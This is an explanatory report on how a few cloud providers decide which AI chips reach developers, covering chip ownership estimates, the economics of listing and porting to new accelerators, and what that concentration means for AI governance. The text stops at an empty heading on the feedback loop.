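# How a Few Cloud Providers Decide Which AI Chips Reach Developers, and What That Means for Governance

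## AI chips, cloud providers and the path from factory to developer

An AI accelerator is a chip suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU), which was first made to draw video-game images. Developers use accelerators for training, which builds a model by running data through it and adjusting it many times, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Either job can occupy thousands of accelerators at once. Few developers can buy that many or have a building that could power them, so most rent.

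Developers rent AI chips mainly from hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres at the largest scale. These are usually listed as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, though Meta has so far kept its chips mostly for its own products. A new accelerator therefore struggles to reach ordinary developers unless one of these companies buys or designs it and then offers it to customers. This gives the companies some influence over which chips spread, and it means governments that want to restrict or monitor AI have only a few firms to deal with. The extent of that influence is harder to establish, and depends partly on the route a chip takes and who holds it at the end.

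### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022, took the ordinary route to developers. Nvidia is the leading seller of merchant chips (chips that any buyer can order), and it designs its chips but owns no factories. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, designing a chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, and accelerator makers release a new one every year or two.

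The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For accelerators, the foundry is almost always the Taiwanese firm TSMC, whose management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators relied on its technology. Rival designers therefore compete for room on the same production lines. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips placed beside it, or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's memory chips, and SK Hynix has over half the market for the high-bandwidth kind. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into a single unit, which the manufacturer tests before release.

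Next, a server manufacturer mounts the packaged chips on boards with ordinary processors and network links. Nvidia often sells to these manufacturers rather than to the company that will run the chips, which makes ownership hard to trace later. At the data centre, electricity may be the scarce resource. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, calculated from CoreWeave's disclosures that each H100 takes up about 1,470 watts of capacity once its share of the server and network is included. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, a newer type of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. It ordered $100 million worth of H100s in the summer of 2022 and had them ready for customers in the first quarter of 2023.

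The last step is the cloud listing, in which a provider offers a chip to its customers. Until then, only the chip's owner can use it.

In-house chips, which cloud companies design for their own data centres, start out the same way. The main examples are Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. They differ at the end of the path, where the same company is the designer, owner and cloud provider. The OECD found that, as of 2025, such chips had typically been available only through the owner's cloud. That has begun to change. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Broadcom, Google's partner in producing TPUs, planned to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

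A chip designer spends heavily before it sells anything, so much depends on finding an anchor customer, a buyer whose orders alone can justify a chip's production and software work. A hyperscaler can be its own anchor customer, and it can also recruit one. Anthropic was using a little over half of all capacity on Amazon's Trainium2 at the end of 2025, according to a rough calculation in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An independent chip company has to find another company to be its anchor customer, and the hyperscalers are the obvious candidates.

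### Buying, renting and calling a model

A developer can meet the chip in three ways, and they differ most in who chooses the hardware.

The first way to get an AI chip is to buy it. The AI company xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, bought chips for two data centres in Memphis that had the computing power of about 550,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. Some ordinary companies buy accelerators to keep control of their data, and US national laboratories buy them for scientific computing. Nvidia also reports large sales to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which are backed by governments outside the US, though companies appear to own most of them. Buyers can choose any chip on the market, but the chips are expensive. Epoch AI puts the price of a recent Nvidia GPU at $30,000 to $40,000 or more, and estimates that one of the same generation typically rents for $3 an hour. At those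 prices, renting a GPU continuously for fourteen to eighteen months would cost as much as buying one, not counting what the buyer would also spend on a server, a building and electricity.

The second way is to rent a machine that contains the chip. Developers run their own software on the hardware, so they still have to know which chip it is and write software for it, but they can choose only from the chips the provider offers. Despite their size, OpenAI and Anthropic work almost entirely this way.

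Under the third arrangement, a managed model service such as Amazon Bedrock, the customer sends a request to a model and gets an answer back without needing to know which chip ran the model. All the large clouds host models from several developers this way, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that the clouds took in roughly $1 billion by serving Claude models in 2025, between a fifth and a quarter of all the revenue from running Claude for customers.

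One route can also run through another. A small software firm that calls Claude directly from Anthropic does not deal with a hyperscaler, but its requests run on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips that Anthropic rents, mostly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic chooses the chips for the firm from what the clouds offer.

### Who owns the chips

No public register lists the owners of the world's AI chips. The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, which counts chips in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU's peak rate is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, the five hyperscalers' share of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

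Google was the largest holder, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That was around a quarter of the total sold since 2022, and roughly three quarters of Google's share was TPUs. The other four got most of their computing power from Nvidia. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

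Epoch first estimated how many chips each designer had sold, mainly from its revenue and average prices. It then divided Nvidia's sales among customers. The firmest evidence for this step is Nvidia's own statement, repeated in various forms since 2024, that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch used analysts' estimates to split that half between companies, and for 2025 settled on about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle. It checked these shares against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta at 11%, for example, but that would have meant Nvidia's share of Meta's spending fell in 2025, during an AI building boom, so Epoch raised the figure. It also allowed for discounts, since a hyperscaler pays perhaps 5 to 10% less per server and so gets more chips for its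 money. It credited TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. The five companies own only around 60% of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, and in-house chips supply most of the difference between that and the headline figure of 71%.

Epoch AI's estimates show that ownership is lopsided, but they are too imprecise for fine comparisons. Epoch gives a range for each company (4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents for Google), and another of its write-ups of the same data put the combined share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The two versions show a similar rise, but their levels differ by several points. Peak arithmetic performance is also only a rough guide to usefulness, since memory and software determine how much of it a given task can use. The estimates also leave out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, which are made in much smaller numbers than Google's and Amazon's.

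The estimate also stops at December 2025, because the figures for the following quarter were not final when Epoch did the analysis. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, which is some reason to doubt that the five companies' share of merchant chips kept rising. Their share of all chips would also depend on how many TPUs and Trainiums were made.

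### Owning, using and renting out

Epoch AI counts a rented chip under the cloud provider that owns it, so its ownership figures don't show who uses the chip. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, September 2026) partly fills this gap with estimates for five leading developers.

| Developer | Computing power in use, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
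|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the large ones because OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres. The figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide up their chips. The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the time, assuming chips enter service three months after sale. The best-known developers were therefore using well under half of the running total. The rest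 presumably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, systems for images, biology and robotics, and the recommendation algorithms behind advertising and social media.

Most of that last use is by the hyperscalers themselves, so much of the computing capacity they own never reaches outside developers. Google has said that its cloud business took around half of its machine-learning capacity in 2025, but that half also runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Multiplying Epoch AI's central estimates gives about 1.1 million H100-equivalents left for everyone else, or a third of the chips Google had running. The estimates are uncertain, and the true figure could be well above or below that.

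Meta is the extreme case because it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world total, but had no cloud division. It was also signing contracts to rent more from Google, Oracle and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius. Without Meta, the hyperscalers' share falls from 71% to about 60%, which is the better starting figure for estimating their control over what developers can rent.

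Meta may soon become a cloud provider too. On 1 July 2026, The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was building a business to lease out spare capacity, though its plans could still change. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed a few days later that the company was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). But by the end of the month he was telling investors that selling "intelligence" should earn a much higher margin than selling computing power directly (Fortune, 2026). The enterprise platform that Meta announced in September fits that preference. *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind* (Estrada, 2026) describes it as models, programming interfaces and agents, and doesn't mention rented machines. If Meta keeps to this approach, it will become another provider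 of managed models, and its choice of chips will affect customers only through price and speed.

### What would make the clouds a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that a few actors control and that others cannot quickly or cheaply bypass. A high market share is necessary but not sufficient, because there must also be few alternatives, and switching to them must be slow. Whether a chokepoint exists can differ between computing power in general and a particular chip. A developer whom Amazon turns away can rent the same Nvidia GPU from Microsoft or CoreWeave, but until recently a developer who wanted a TPU could get one only from Google. A start-up whose chip no cloud will list has to sell it machine by machine to buyers with their own data centres.

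The evidence on alternative routes is mixed. There are dozens of neoclouds, and together they may own most of the roughly one quarter of Nvidia computing power that Epoch AI cannot assign to a large owner. But each is small compared with the hyperscalers. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the US and Europe combined, yet Epoch AI puts it at about 850,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of Google's total. CoreWeave is also not fully separate from the hyperscalers. In the first quarter of 2026 a single customer supplied 45% of its revenue, and Epoch AI thinks that customer was almost certainly Microsoft, which rents neocloud capacity and passes it on to its own customers. Some of CoreWeave's chips may therefore reach developers under a hyperscaler's name, in which case the ownership figures understate the hyperscalers' reach.

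Some developers can switch suppliers much faster than others. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, already a customer of Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave as a supplier and then agreed to rent all of SpaceX's first Memphis data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. The first site alone had a quarter as much computing capacity as Anthropic had been using in total at the end of 2025, and its owner had not been in the cloud business a year earlier. Anthropic could do this because it had the money and its software already ran on Nvidia's GPUs as well as on TPUs and Trainium. A developer with one engineer to spare and code for a single type of chip would find it harder to switch, even if the same machines were for rent.

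## How a cloud provider decides whether to offer a chip

Cloud providers do not publish how they choose accelerators, but engineers' accounts, product announcements and the occasional public refusal show most of the process. A provider tests samples by running its own models on them. If the results are good, it checks whether the machines suit its data centres, whether customers can share them safely and who will repair them. It then settles on a volume, a price and a form of launch. The steps overlap in practice, since a provider may be negotiating volume while its engineers are still testing.

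### Samples and tests

The designer usually supplies early units, with the software to run them, before mass production. It is more dependent on the deal than the provider is. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced its MI300X in June 2023 without naming a major customer, and its shares fell by almost 4%. AMD was then trying to win over cloud providers by offering a range of parts for building complete systems. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had not yet decided whether to use the chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS considers diversifying its AI server offerings with AMD's new chips* (2023).

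The provider then runs its own models on the samples, because peak speed is a poor guide to how a chip handles real work. Facebook, now Meta, was not a cloud provider, but it faced the same problem when it first put inference accelerators into its data centres. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes what Facebook's models needed. A recommendation model had about 100 milliseconds to score 150 to 180 items, and had to look things up in tables of more than 100 billion numbers, so memory mattered as much as arithmetic. A language model of about one gigabyte was too big for the fast memory on the chip, so its speed depended on how quickly data arrived from outside. Some accelerators also need every input to have a fixed size. Because sentences vary in length, this meant padding each sentence to one of a few set lengths and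 preparing a separate version of the model for each length.

Facebook also considered a chip's software. Its engineers thought that the tools chip vendors typically supplied could run many applications but were too hard to inspect, debug and adjust for use at large scale. Work to speed up a model with one vendor's tools also couldn't be reused on another vendor's chip. Facebook built much of its own software instead, which would have been hard for a smaller buyer.

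A chip can pass a quick trial and still fail in service. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of two large models running on accelerators from the Chinese company Huawei, found that a system could start up normally while its inference was broken. The start-up checks ran different parts of the code than real requests did, so some faults appeared only with the first real request or under sustained load. Features that worked separately also failed in combination. The engineers got both models to run correctly, but patching, tuning and operating the system cost more than acquiring the hardware. Peddie (2026), in *AMD targets cloud training and inference*, advises buyers of AMD's newest chips to start from the intended workload and test the complete system against agreed criteria.

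### Racks, tenants and repairs

Facebook's accelerators were easy to house because each card drew about 13 watts, and the company put six of them beside an ordinary processor in a server design it already used. A current product such as AMD's Helios is a much bigger commitment. Helios is a whole rack containing 72 GPUs, and *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts its price at $5 million to $5.5 million. A data centre that lacks the right power supply and cooling cannot take such a rack without rebuilding.

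A provider can reduce this cost by using one rack design for several chips. According to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, AWS is designing its future Trainium4 to fit the rack standard that Nvidia uses, so that it can keep the same trays, cooling and power delivery and mix the two companies' chips. This makes things simpler for AWS and Nvidia, but doesn't help a chip designer whose machine has an unusual shape or cooling system.

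Cloud providers can also object to the connections between chips, because whoever supplies them gains some control over the rest of the system. Around 2023 AWS declined to use Nvidia's NVLink connections. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ITPro's *Will Nvidia's AI dominance shake up the public cloud 'big three'?* that AWS thought they would give Nvidia too much control, and that Nvidia was sending its first H100s to more cooperative clouds. That is one analyst's reading. AWS has since become more willing to use NVLink, and its Trainium4 plans include a version of it.

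Facebook ran only its own models on its accelerators, but a cloud provider rents chips to outside customers, some of whom compete with one another. It has to stop one customer from reading data that another has left in a chip's memory, and keep all of them away from the software that controls the machine. AWS relies for much of this on Nitro, a family of cards it designs to handle networking and to separate customers from its own control systems. In December 2026 AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, cited Nitro's security as one reason customers rent Nvidia GPUs from AWS. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reported that even AWS's newest Nvidia machines use a network built on the latest Nitro card. Any other chip would presumably have to work with Nitro too, and a designer that has sold only to laboratories, where one owner trusts all the users, may have extra work to do.

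A provider also has to plan for breakdowns. *SuperBench* (2024), a paper on checking cloud AI hardware before it fails, attributes most incidents to fast-changing chips, data centre conditions and immature software. Defective network links, for example, were 35 times as common in tropical data centres as at higher latitudes. Nvidia and AMD each released new software versions every month or two, and some new GPUs worked only with the newer ones. Most AI jobs cannot continue after a fault, so a failed part may stop a lot of work. The provider therefore needs spare parts and technicians who know the chip, whether it owns a thousand units or a hundred thousand.

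### Committing to a volume

A chip designer has to reserve factory capacity and memory long before it delivers anything, so it wants the cloud provider to promise to buy a certain volume. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarises a company filing. A smaller designer cannot take on that kind of risk without an anchor customer.

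The few documented cases suggest that a working chip is most likely to be dropped at this stage, because the provider expects too little demand. AWS had shown interest in AMD's MI300X at its launch but still did not offer it by December 2024. Gadi Hutt, a director at Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs Trainium, said that AWS follows customer demand and would have no reason to hold back if customers strongly indicated a need. Tom's Hardware's *Weak demand prevents Amazon from deploying AMD's Instinct AI accelerators* (2024), which relayed his remarks from Business Insider, added that AMD's software was less robust than Nvidia's and put many developers off. AMD called the report inaccurate and said it was actively working with AWS, but its statement did not indicate that AWS planned to offer the chip.

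Other companies did adopt the MI300X. According to Kearney's *Breaking the GPU stronghold* (2025), Microsoft rented it out on Azure, Oracle planned to install tens of thousands, and Meta used it at scale for its Llama models. The hardware was evidently good enough for large data centres, so AWS's decision was more likely commercial than technical. Meta could use the chips for its own work without waiting for outside customers. Microsoft has the same advantage with its next AMD purchase. In July 2026 it agreed to install Helios racks "at scale" for both internal and external use, though it did not disclose how many, according to Kampman's *Microsoft will deploy AMD's Helios rack-scale AI accelerator 'at scale' on Azure* (2026).

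Other chips run into trouble earlier. Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator came about a year late because of software and production problems, and Kearney reports that Intel cut its 2024 shipment forecast by about 30%. IBM's cloud, which is much smaller than the hyperscalers', was the first to offer the chip publicly. Many more chips probably fail early than is publicly known, because neither chipmakers nor cloud providers have much reason to announce that a sample performed badly.

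A large AI developer can also make the commitment itself. In July 2026, Anthropic agreed to a deal with AMD for two gigawatts of MI450 chips (Lilly, 2026, *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal*). An order of that size gives AMD its volume without a cloud provider having to guess how many customers will want the chips.

### What a chip costs per useful hour

Weak demand matters so much because an idle chip still costs money. The provider has paid for it, and the building, staff and much of the power supply are there whether or not anyone rents it. A simple formula captures this:

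cost per useful hour = (price ÷ lifetime hours + hourly running cost) ÷ utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's lifetime in which it does useful work. For illustration, a $30,000 chip with a four-year life (35,040 hours) costs about $0.86 an hour to own. Running costs of $0.60 an hour bring the total to about $1.46. If the chip is busy 80% of the time, each useful hour costs about $1.82.

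A rival chip priced at $15,000 costs $1.03 an hour to own and run. At 80% utilisation it would cost $1.29 per useful hour, which is only 29% less than the expensive chip, although its purchase price is 50% lower. It has to be busy about 56% of the time to match the expensive chip's cost per useful hour. The table gives the break-even utilisation for other prices.

| Rival's price | Cost per hour, including running costs | Utilisation needed to match a $30,000 chip at 80% |
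|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | $1.28 | 71% |
| $21,000 | $1.20 | 66% |
| $15,000 | $1.03 | 56% |
| Free | $0.60 | 33% |

Even a free chip would be a bad deal if it sat idle more than two thirds of the time. According to Kearney, AMD sold the MI300X for 20 to 30% less than comparable Nvidia chips, which corresponds to the $24,000 and $21,000 rows. If AWS expected customers to rent AMD machines 64% of the time, compared with 80% for Nvidia machines, that discount would not have made up for the lost rental income.

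If the $15,000 chip did only four fifths as much work per hour, it would need to be busy 71% of the time to break even. A cheaper chip has a bigger advantage when prices are higher, because the purchase then makes up more of the total cost. A Helios rack works out at roughly $70,000 per GPU, including a share of everything else in the rack. If a rival chip cost $35,000 and running costs were unchanged, the break-even utilisation would fall to 49%, though a chip that powerful would also use more electricity.

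The formula leaves out the engineering needed to make a new chip usable, which was the largest cost in the study of Huawei's accelerators. This cost is mostly fixed, so it is higher per chip in small orders. If a provider spent $20 million on this engineering, that would add $20,000 per chip to an order of 1,000, but only $400 per chip to an order of 50,000. A small trial order can therefore make a good chip look expensive.

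### Renting out the machine or the model

The provider can launch the chip as a rented machine. AWS did this with Nvidia's Rubin chips on 1 December 2026, and customers could bring the Nvidia software they already had. With an unfamiliar chip, each customer first has to port its software, which means doing the engineering work needed to make software written for one chip run well on another. Many won't do that for a machine they only want to try.

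A managed model service removes that obstacle. The provider or the chip's designer adapts a model once, and anyone who calls the model can then use the new chip without writing new code. The provider can begin with one popular model and add others later. It also gains control over utilisation, on which the whole purchase depends, because it can direct requests to the new chips until they are full. When it rents out machines instead, it has to wait for customers to choose the new chips.

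This route suits small designers because few customers have software ready to run on their chips. In October 2026, Oracle and the chip designer Cerebras announced plans to offer Cerebras's fast inference through Oracle's cloud in 2027. Sacra's *Cerebras Systems* notes that customers would not have to buy their own systems, and that the companies did not disclose how much equipment was involved.

A managed service only helps with models the provider has chosen to host. A developer who wants to train a new model or run heavily modified code still needs direct access to the chip. Because customers of a managed service never work with the chip directly, they don't write software for it or learn its strengths. Its designer therefore earns revenue but gains few developers who would specifically request the chip. Outsiders could use Microsoft's Maia, for example, only indirectly. According to Kearney,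 as of October 2025 Microsoft used it for its own services and for running OpenAI's GPT-4, and did not make it available to external customers.

### When designing a chip pays

The largest providers can also avoid the supplier's price by designing their own chip. The number of chips needed to break even is the design cost divided by the saving per chip, so if a design costs $1 billion and each in-house chip saves $15,000 compared with buying one, the provider breaks even after about 67,000 chips. The OECD's estimate for chip design is below $1 billion, but a cloud company also has to pay for software and may need more than one attempt.

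The saving comes from Nvidia's high profit margin. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, meaning that about a quarter of its revenue went on making and delivering its products. It expects 71 to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If the 74.8% average applied to a $30,000 chip, Nvidia would have spent about $7,500 on producing it. A cloud company that spent twice as much to make its own chip would still save $15,000.

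Only very large buyers can use this opening. For a neocloud that needs 20,000 chips, a $1 billion design would add $50,000 to the cost of each, more than the full price of the Nvidia chip in the example. AWS plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years, and 67,000 is about 3% of that. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from its largest cloud customers was $60.1 billion in the latest quarter. At its average margin, about $45 billion of that was gross profit, which gives those customers a strong reason to look for something cheaper.

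AWS had deployed more than a million Trainium chips by its conference in late 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck*. That is about fifteen times the illustrative break-even, but the total covers several generations, each with its own design cost, and the older, slower chips probably saved much less than $15,000 each.

The in-house chip also has to be used enough to save money. In the earlier example, a $15,000 chip that ran at 70% utilisation rather than 80% would save only about $8,600 over its life, and the break-even would rise to about 116,000 chips. At 56% there would be no saving, however many chips the company made. Internal work and anchor customers help keep the chips in use, and Amazon now also has the option of selling Trainium3 to outside buyers next year.

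### Judging rivals' chips

A provider with its own chip has a reason to be less enthusiastic about others. A customer who rents an AMD machine from AWS might otherwise have rented Trainium, on which AWS pays no margin to AMD or Nvidia. Samples also let the provider see early how a competitor's chip performs. After launch, the provider sets the rental price, and in a managed service it chooses which chip handles each request.

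The MI300X case shows how hard it is to separate this interest from honest commercial judgement. Hutt, who cited weak demand, worked for the unit that designs Trainium, and Tom's Hardware noted that this made Hutt something of an interested party. It also suggested how AWS's own chip could hurt AMD's without any unfair treatment. AWS could rent out Trainium cheaply because it was not paying another designer's premium. Customers who wanted familiar software could rent Nvidia GPUs, and those who wanted a low price could rent Trainium, which left little room for a third chip.

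Amazon has since partly separated the two roles. In December 2025 it moved Annapurna out of AWS into an organisation with its own profit-and-loss account, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). AWS's managers are now less directly responsible for Trainium's results, but both organisations report to Amazon's chief executive, who benefits if Trainium succeeds.

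Providers answer that customers would leave if they could not get the chips they wanted. An AWS executive told Technology Magazine (2026) that Nvidia served the vast majority of workloads, and that Trainium would have to win customers by offering better value. AWS's actions fit this account, since Garman announced the 2 million extra Nvidia GPUs in the same speech in which he promoted Trainium4. Google, which has the most successful in-house chip, was also among the first clouds to receive Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

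This is good evidence that a cloud cannot shut out Nvidia, whose chips customers already know and could rent from many other companies. It is much weaker evidence about a newcomer. Customers mostly ask for chips that their software runs on, and they have little chance to write software for a chip they can't rent. A provider that waits for strong demand before listing a chip may therefore never see any, even if it isn't trying to protect its own product. A very large customer can break this cycle with a direct order, as Anthropic did with AMD, but most developers are too small to do that.

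Outright exclusion of other companies' chips looks unlikely as a general policy, because AWS has signed a binding term sheet to put Cerebras chips in its own data centres. Cerebras disclosed the agreement in its 2026 share-offering document. But in December 2026, Amazon announced Trainium3SR, its own system for the same kind of very fast inference. AWS will then set prices for both and decide which requests go to each.

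## Why software ties developers to the chips already on offer

The customer demand that cloud providers wait for depends heavily on software, which can take months to move to a different chip. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework, and a PyTorch program contains little that is specific to the chip it will run on. But several layers of software sit between the program and the hardware, and somebody has to adapt each layer to every new kind of chip.

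### From a model to a chip

The top layer is the framework, a library of ready-made operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers or sorting a list, that developers combine into a model. PyTorch is the most popular, and Google's JAX is its main competitor. Below the framework, a compiler translates the operations into instructions for a particular chip and merges steps where it can. Google's compiler for TPUs is called XLA.

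Compilers rarely produce the fastest code for the most demanding operations, so engineers write the code for these operations, known as kernels, by hand. Nvidia has a large collection of kernels in the libraries of CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs. A company that serves a model to many users also needs a serving engine, which groups requests together and stores what the model has already computed about each conversation so that the chip doesn't repeat the work for every new word. The main open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to LMSYS (2026).

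If the framework has no version of an operation for a new chip, the program stops with an error. Compiler problems often involve input sizes. The XLA compiler works best when it knows the dimensions of every input in advance, and a sentence of a new length may force it to compile the program again while the user waits. Facebook padded sentences to a few set lengths for a similar reason.

Badly fitted kernels are harder to notice, because the model runs but wastes much of the chip. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, multiplies numbers on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Language models relate each word to earlier ones in a step called attention, which they split among many "heads", often of size 64. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, point out that a head of 64 fills only a quarter of the grid's width. The other cells multiply zeros, so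 the attention step can use at most 25% of the grid unless engineers write a kernel that packs the numbers more tightly. A head of 64 loses almost no performance on an Nvidia H100, so a developer who works on GPUs has no reason to avoid it.

The serving engine must also suit the chip's memory. For some models, the TPU software stored conversation data in a layout that left half of every block empty. Rearranging the data doubled the usable space and raised output by 16.5% in a test with 128 simultaneous requests.

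Moving to a different chip can also change a model's answers. Chips round numbers as they add them, so two chips that add in a different order get slightly different results, and the differences can build up over a model's many layers. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI test in which the accuracy of one open-weight model, GLM-4.6, on a set of hard science questions ranged from roughly 0% to 85% depending on which company was serving it. Faulty setups probably explain more of that gap than rounding does, but a developer who changes chips has to check for both.

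### The hardware lottery

Researchers meet the same obstacle when they try out a new idea. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, including backpropagation, which adjusts a network according to its errors, but deep networks took decades to win wide acceptance. Ordinary processors moved data to and from memory through a single narrow channel, which was far too slow for the matrix multiplications in a deep network. GPUs, which chipmakers had developed for graphics, happened to solve the problem. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

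Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules. Neural network researchers usually had to write in a lower-level language, which made programming slower and more awkward.

Hooker expected the lottery to get worse as companies built chips specifically for today's neural networks. Capsule networks, for example, an image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how an object's parts fit together, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models. Nearly all are transformers, and chips tuned for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

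The historical case is convincing because neural networks succeeded once suitable hardware arrived. It is much harder to show that hardware is holding back any particular idea today. Capsule networks might have failed on ideal chips too, and Hooker acknowledged that it is hard to know what would have happened with different hardware. But if the argument is even partly right, a cloud provider's choice of chips affects research as well as prices, because researchers who rent chips can only test ideas that run tolerably on the ones the provider offers.

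### How much code survived a move

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues, 2023) tested how well functions from PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow, an older Google framework, run on different chips. The team counted how often each function appeared in a large collection of public Python code. From each framework they took the 20 most-used functions and 50 others, five at random from each tenth of the popularity ranking. Removing duplicates and functions they could not test left 63 to 65 per framework. They ran each function's tests, mostly taken from the framework itself, on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

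| Framework | Functions failing some or all tests on the GPU | Functions failing some or all tests on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that did work on the TPU, about 81% took more than ten times as long as on the GPU, and one used for sorting took about 6,000 times as long. Popular functions were no more reliable, with 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failing on the TPU.

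The JAX results help explain why. The same TPU ran 97% of JAX's functions without a failure, and 92% ran faster there than on the GPU. Google designed JAX with XLA in mind, whereas PyTorch's support for TPUs was added later in a separate library. The failures therefore depended largely on where engineers had spent their time, so more work could fix many of them.

The slowdowns would probably have been smaller in a real project. The tests were short, so compiling code and moving data onto the TPU took up a large share of the running time, and that share would shrink in a training run that lasts weeks. The failure rates are more informative, because one missing function can stop a whole program, but they describe software that is now several years old.

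### When a port pays for itself

A developer with working GPU code has to decide whether a cheaper chip is worth the trouble. Porting pays if:

porting cost < yearly spending on chips × saving × years of use

Suppose a port costs $1 million and cuts the chip bill by 30%. The last column of the table adds $150,000 a year for upkeep, because models, frameworks and chips keep changing after the first port.

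| Yearly spending on chips | Yearly saving | Time to recover the cost | With upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $60,000 | about 17 years | never |
| $2 million | $600,000 | about 1.7 years | about 2.2 years |
| $20 million | $6 million | about 2 months | about 2 months |

If the developer expects to use the new chip for three years, the port makes sense only if yearly spending exceeds roughly $1.1 million, even before counting upkeep.

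A port saves money only if it lowers the cost per unit of work, and poor kernels raise that cost by reducing how much work the chip does per hour. A chip that rents for 40% less but does 15% less work per hour saves about 29% per unit of work. If it does only half as much work per hour, each unit costs 20% more than before, and the port would lose money at any scale.

The largest users therefore port first. A company that spends $1 billion a year would recover the $1 million in little more than a day, and even a $100 million port would pay for itself in four months. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that Anthropic and Google relied on TPUs and Trainium for most of the training and inference of what were then the two best models. Smaller companies can port too, but it takes sustained work. The speech-recognition company Deepgram reported gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning,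 according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026).

Small users can still benefit if someone else pays for the port. Once engineers have adapted vLLM to a chip, anyone who serves a supported open-weight model through vLLM can use their work. A thousand companies spending $200,000 each would together save $60 million a year, although none could justify the port alone. The chip's owner has the clearest reason to pay, because it earns money from customers who move to the chip.

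### The feedback loop

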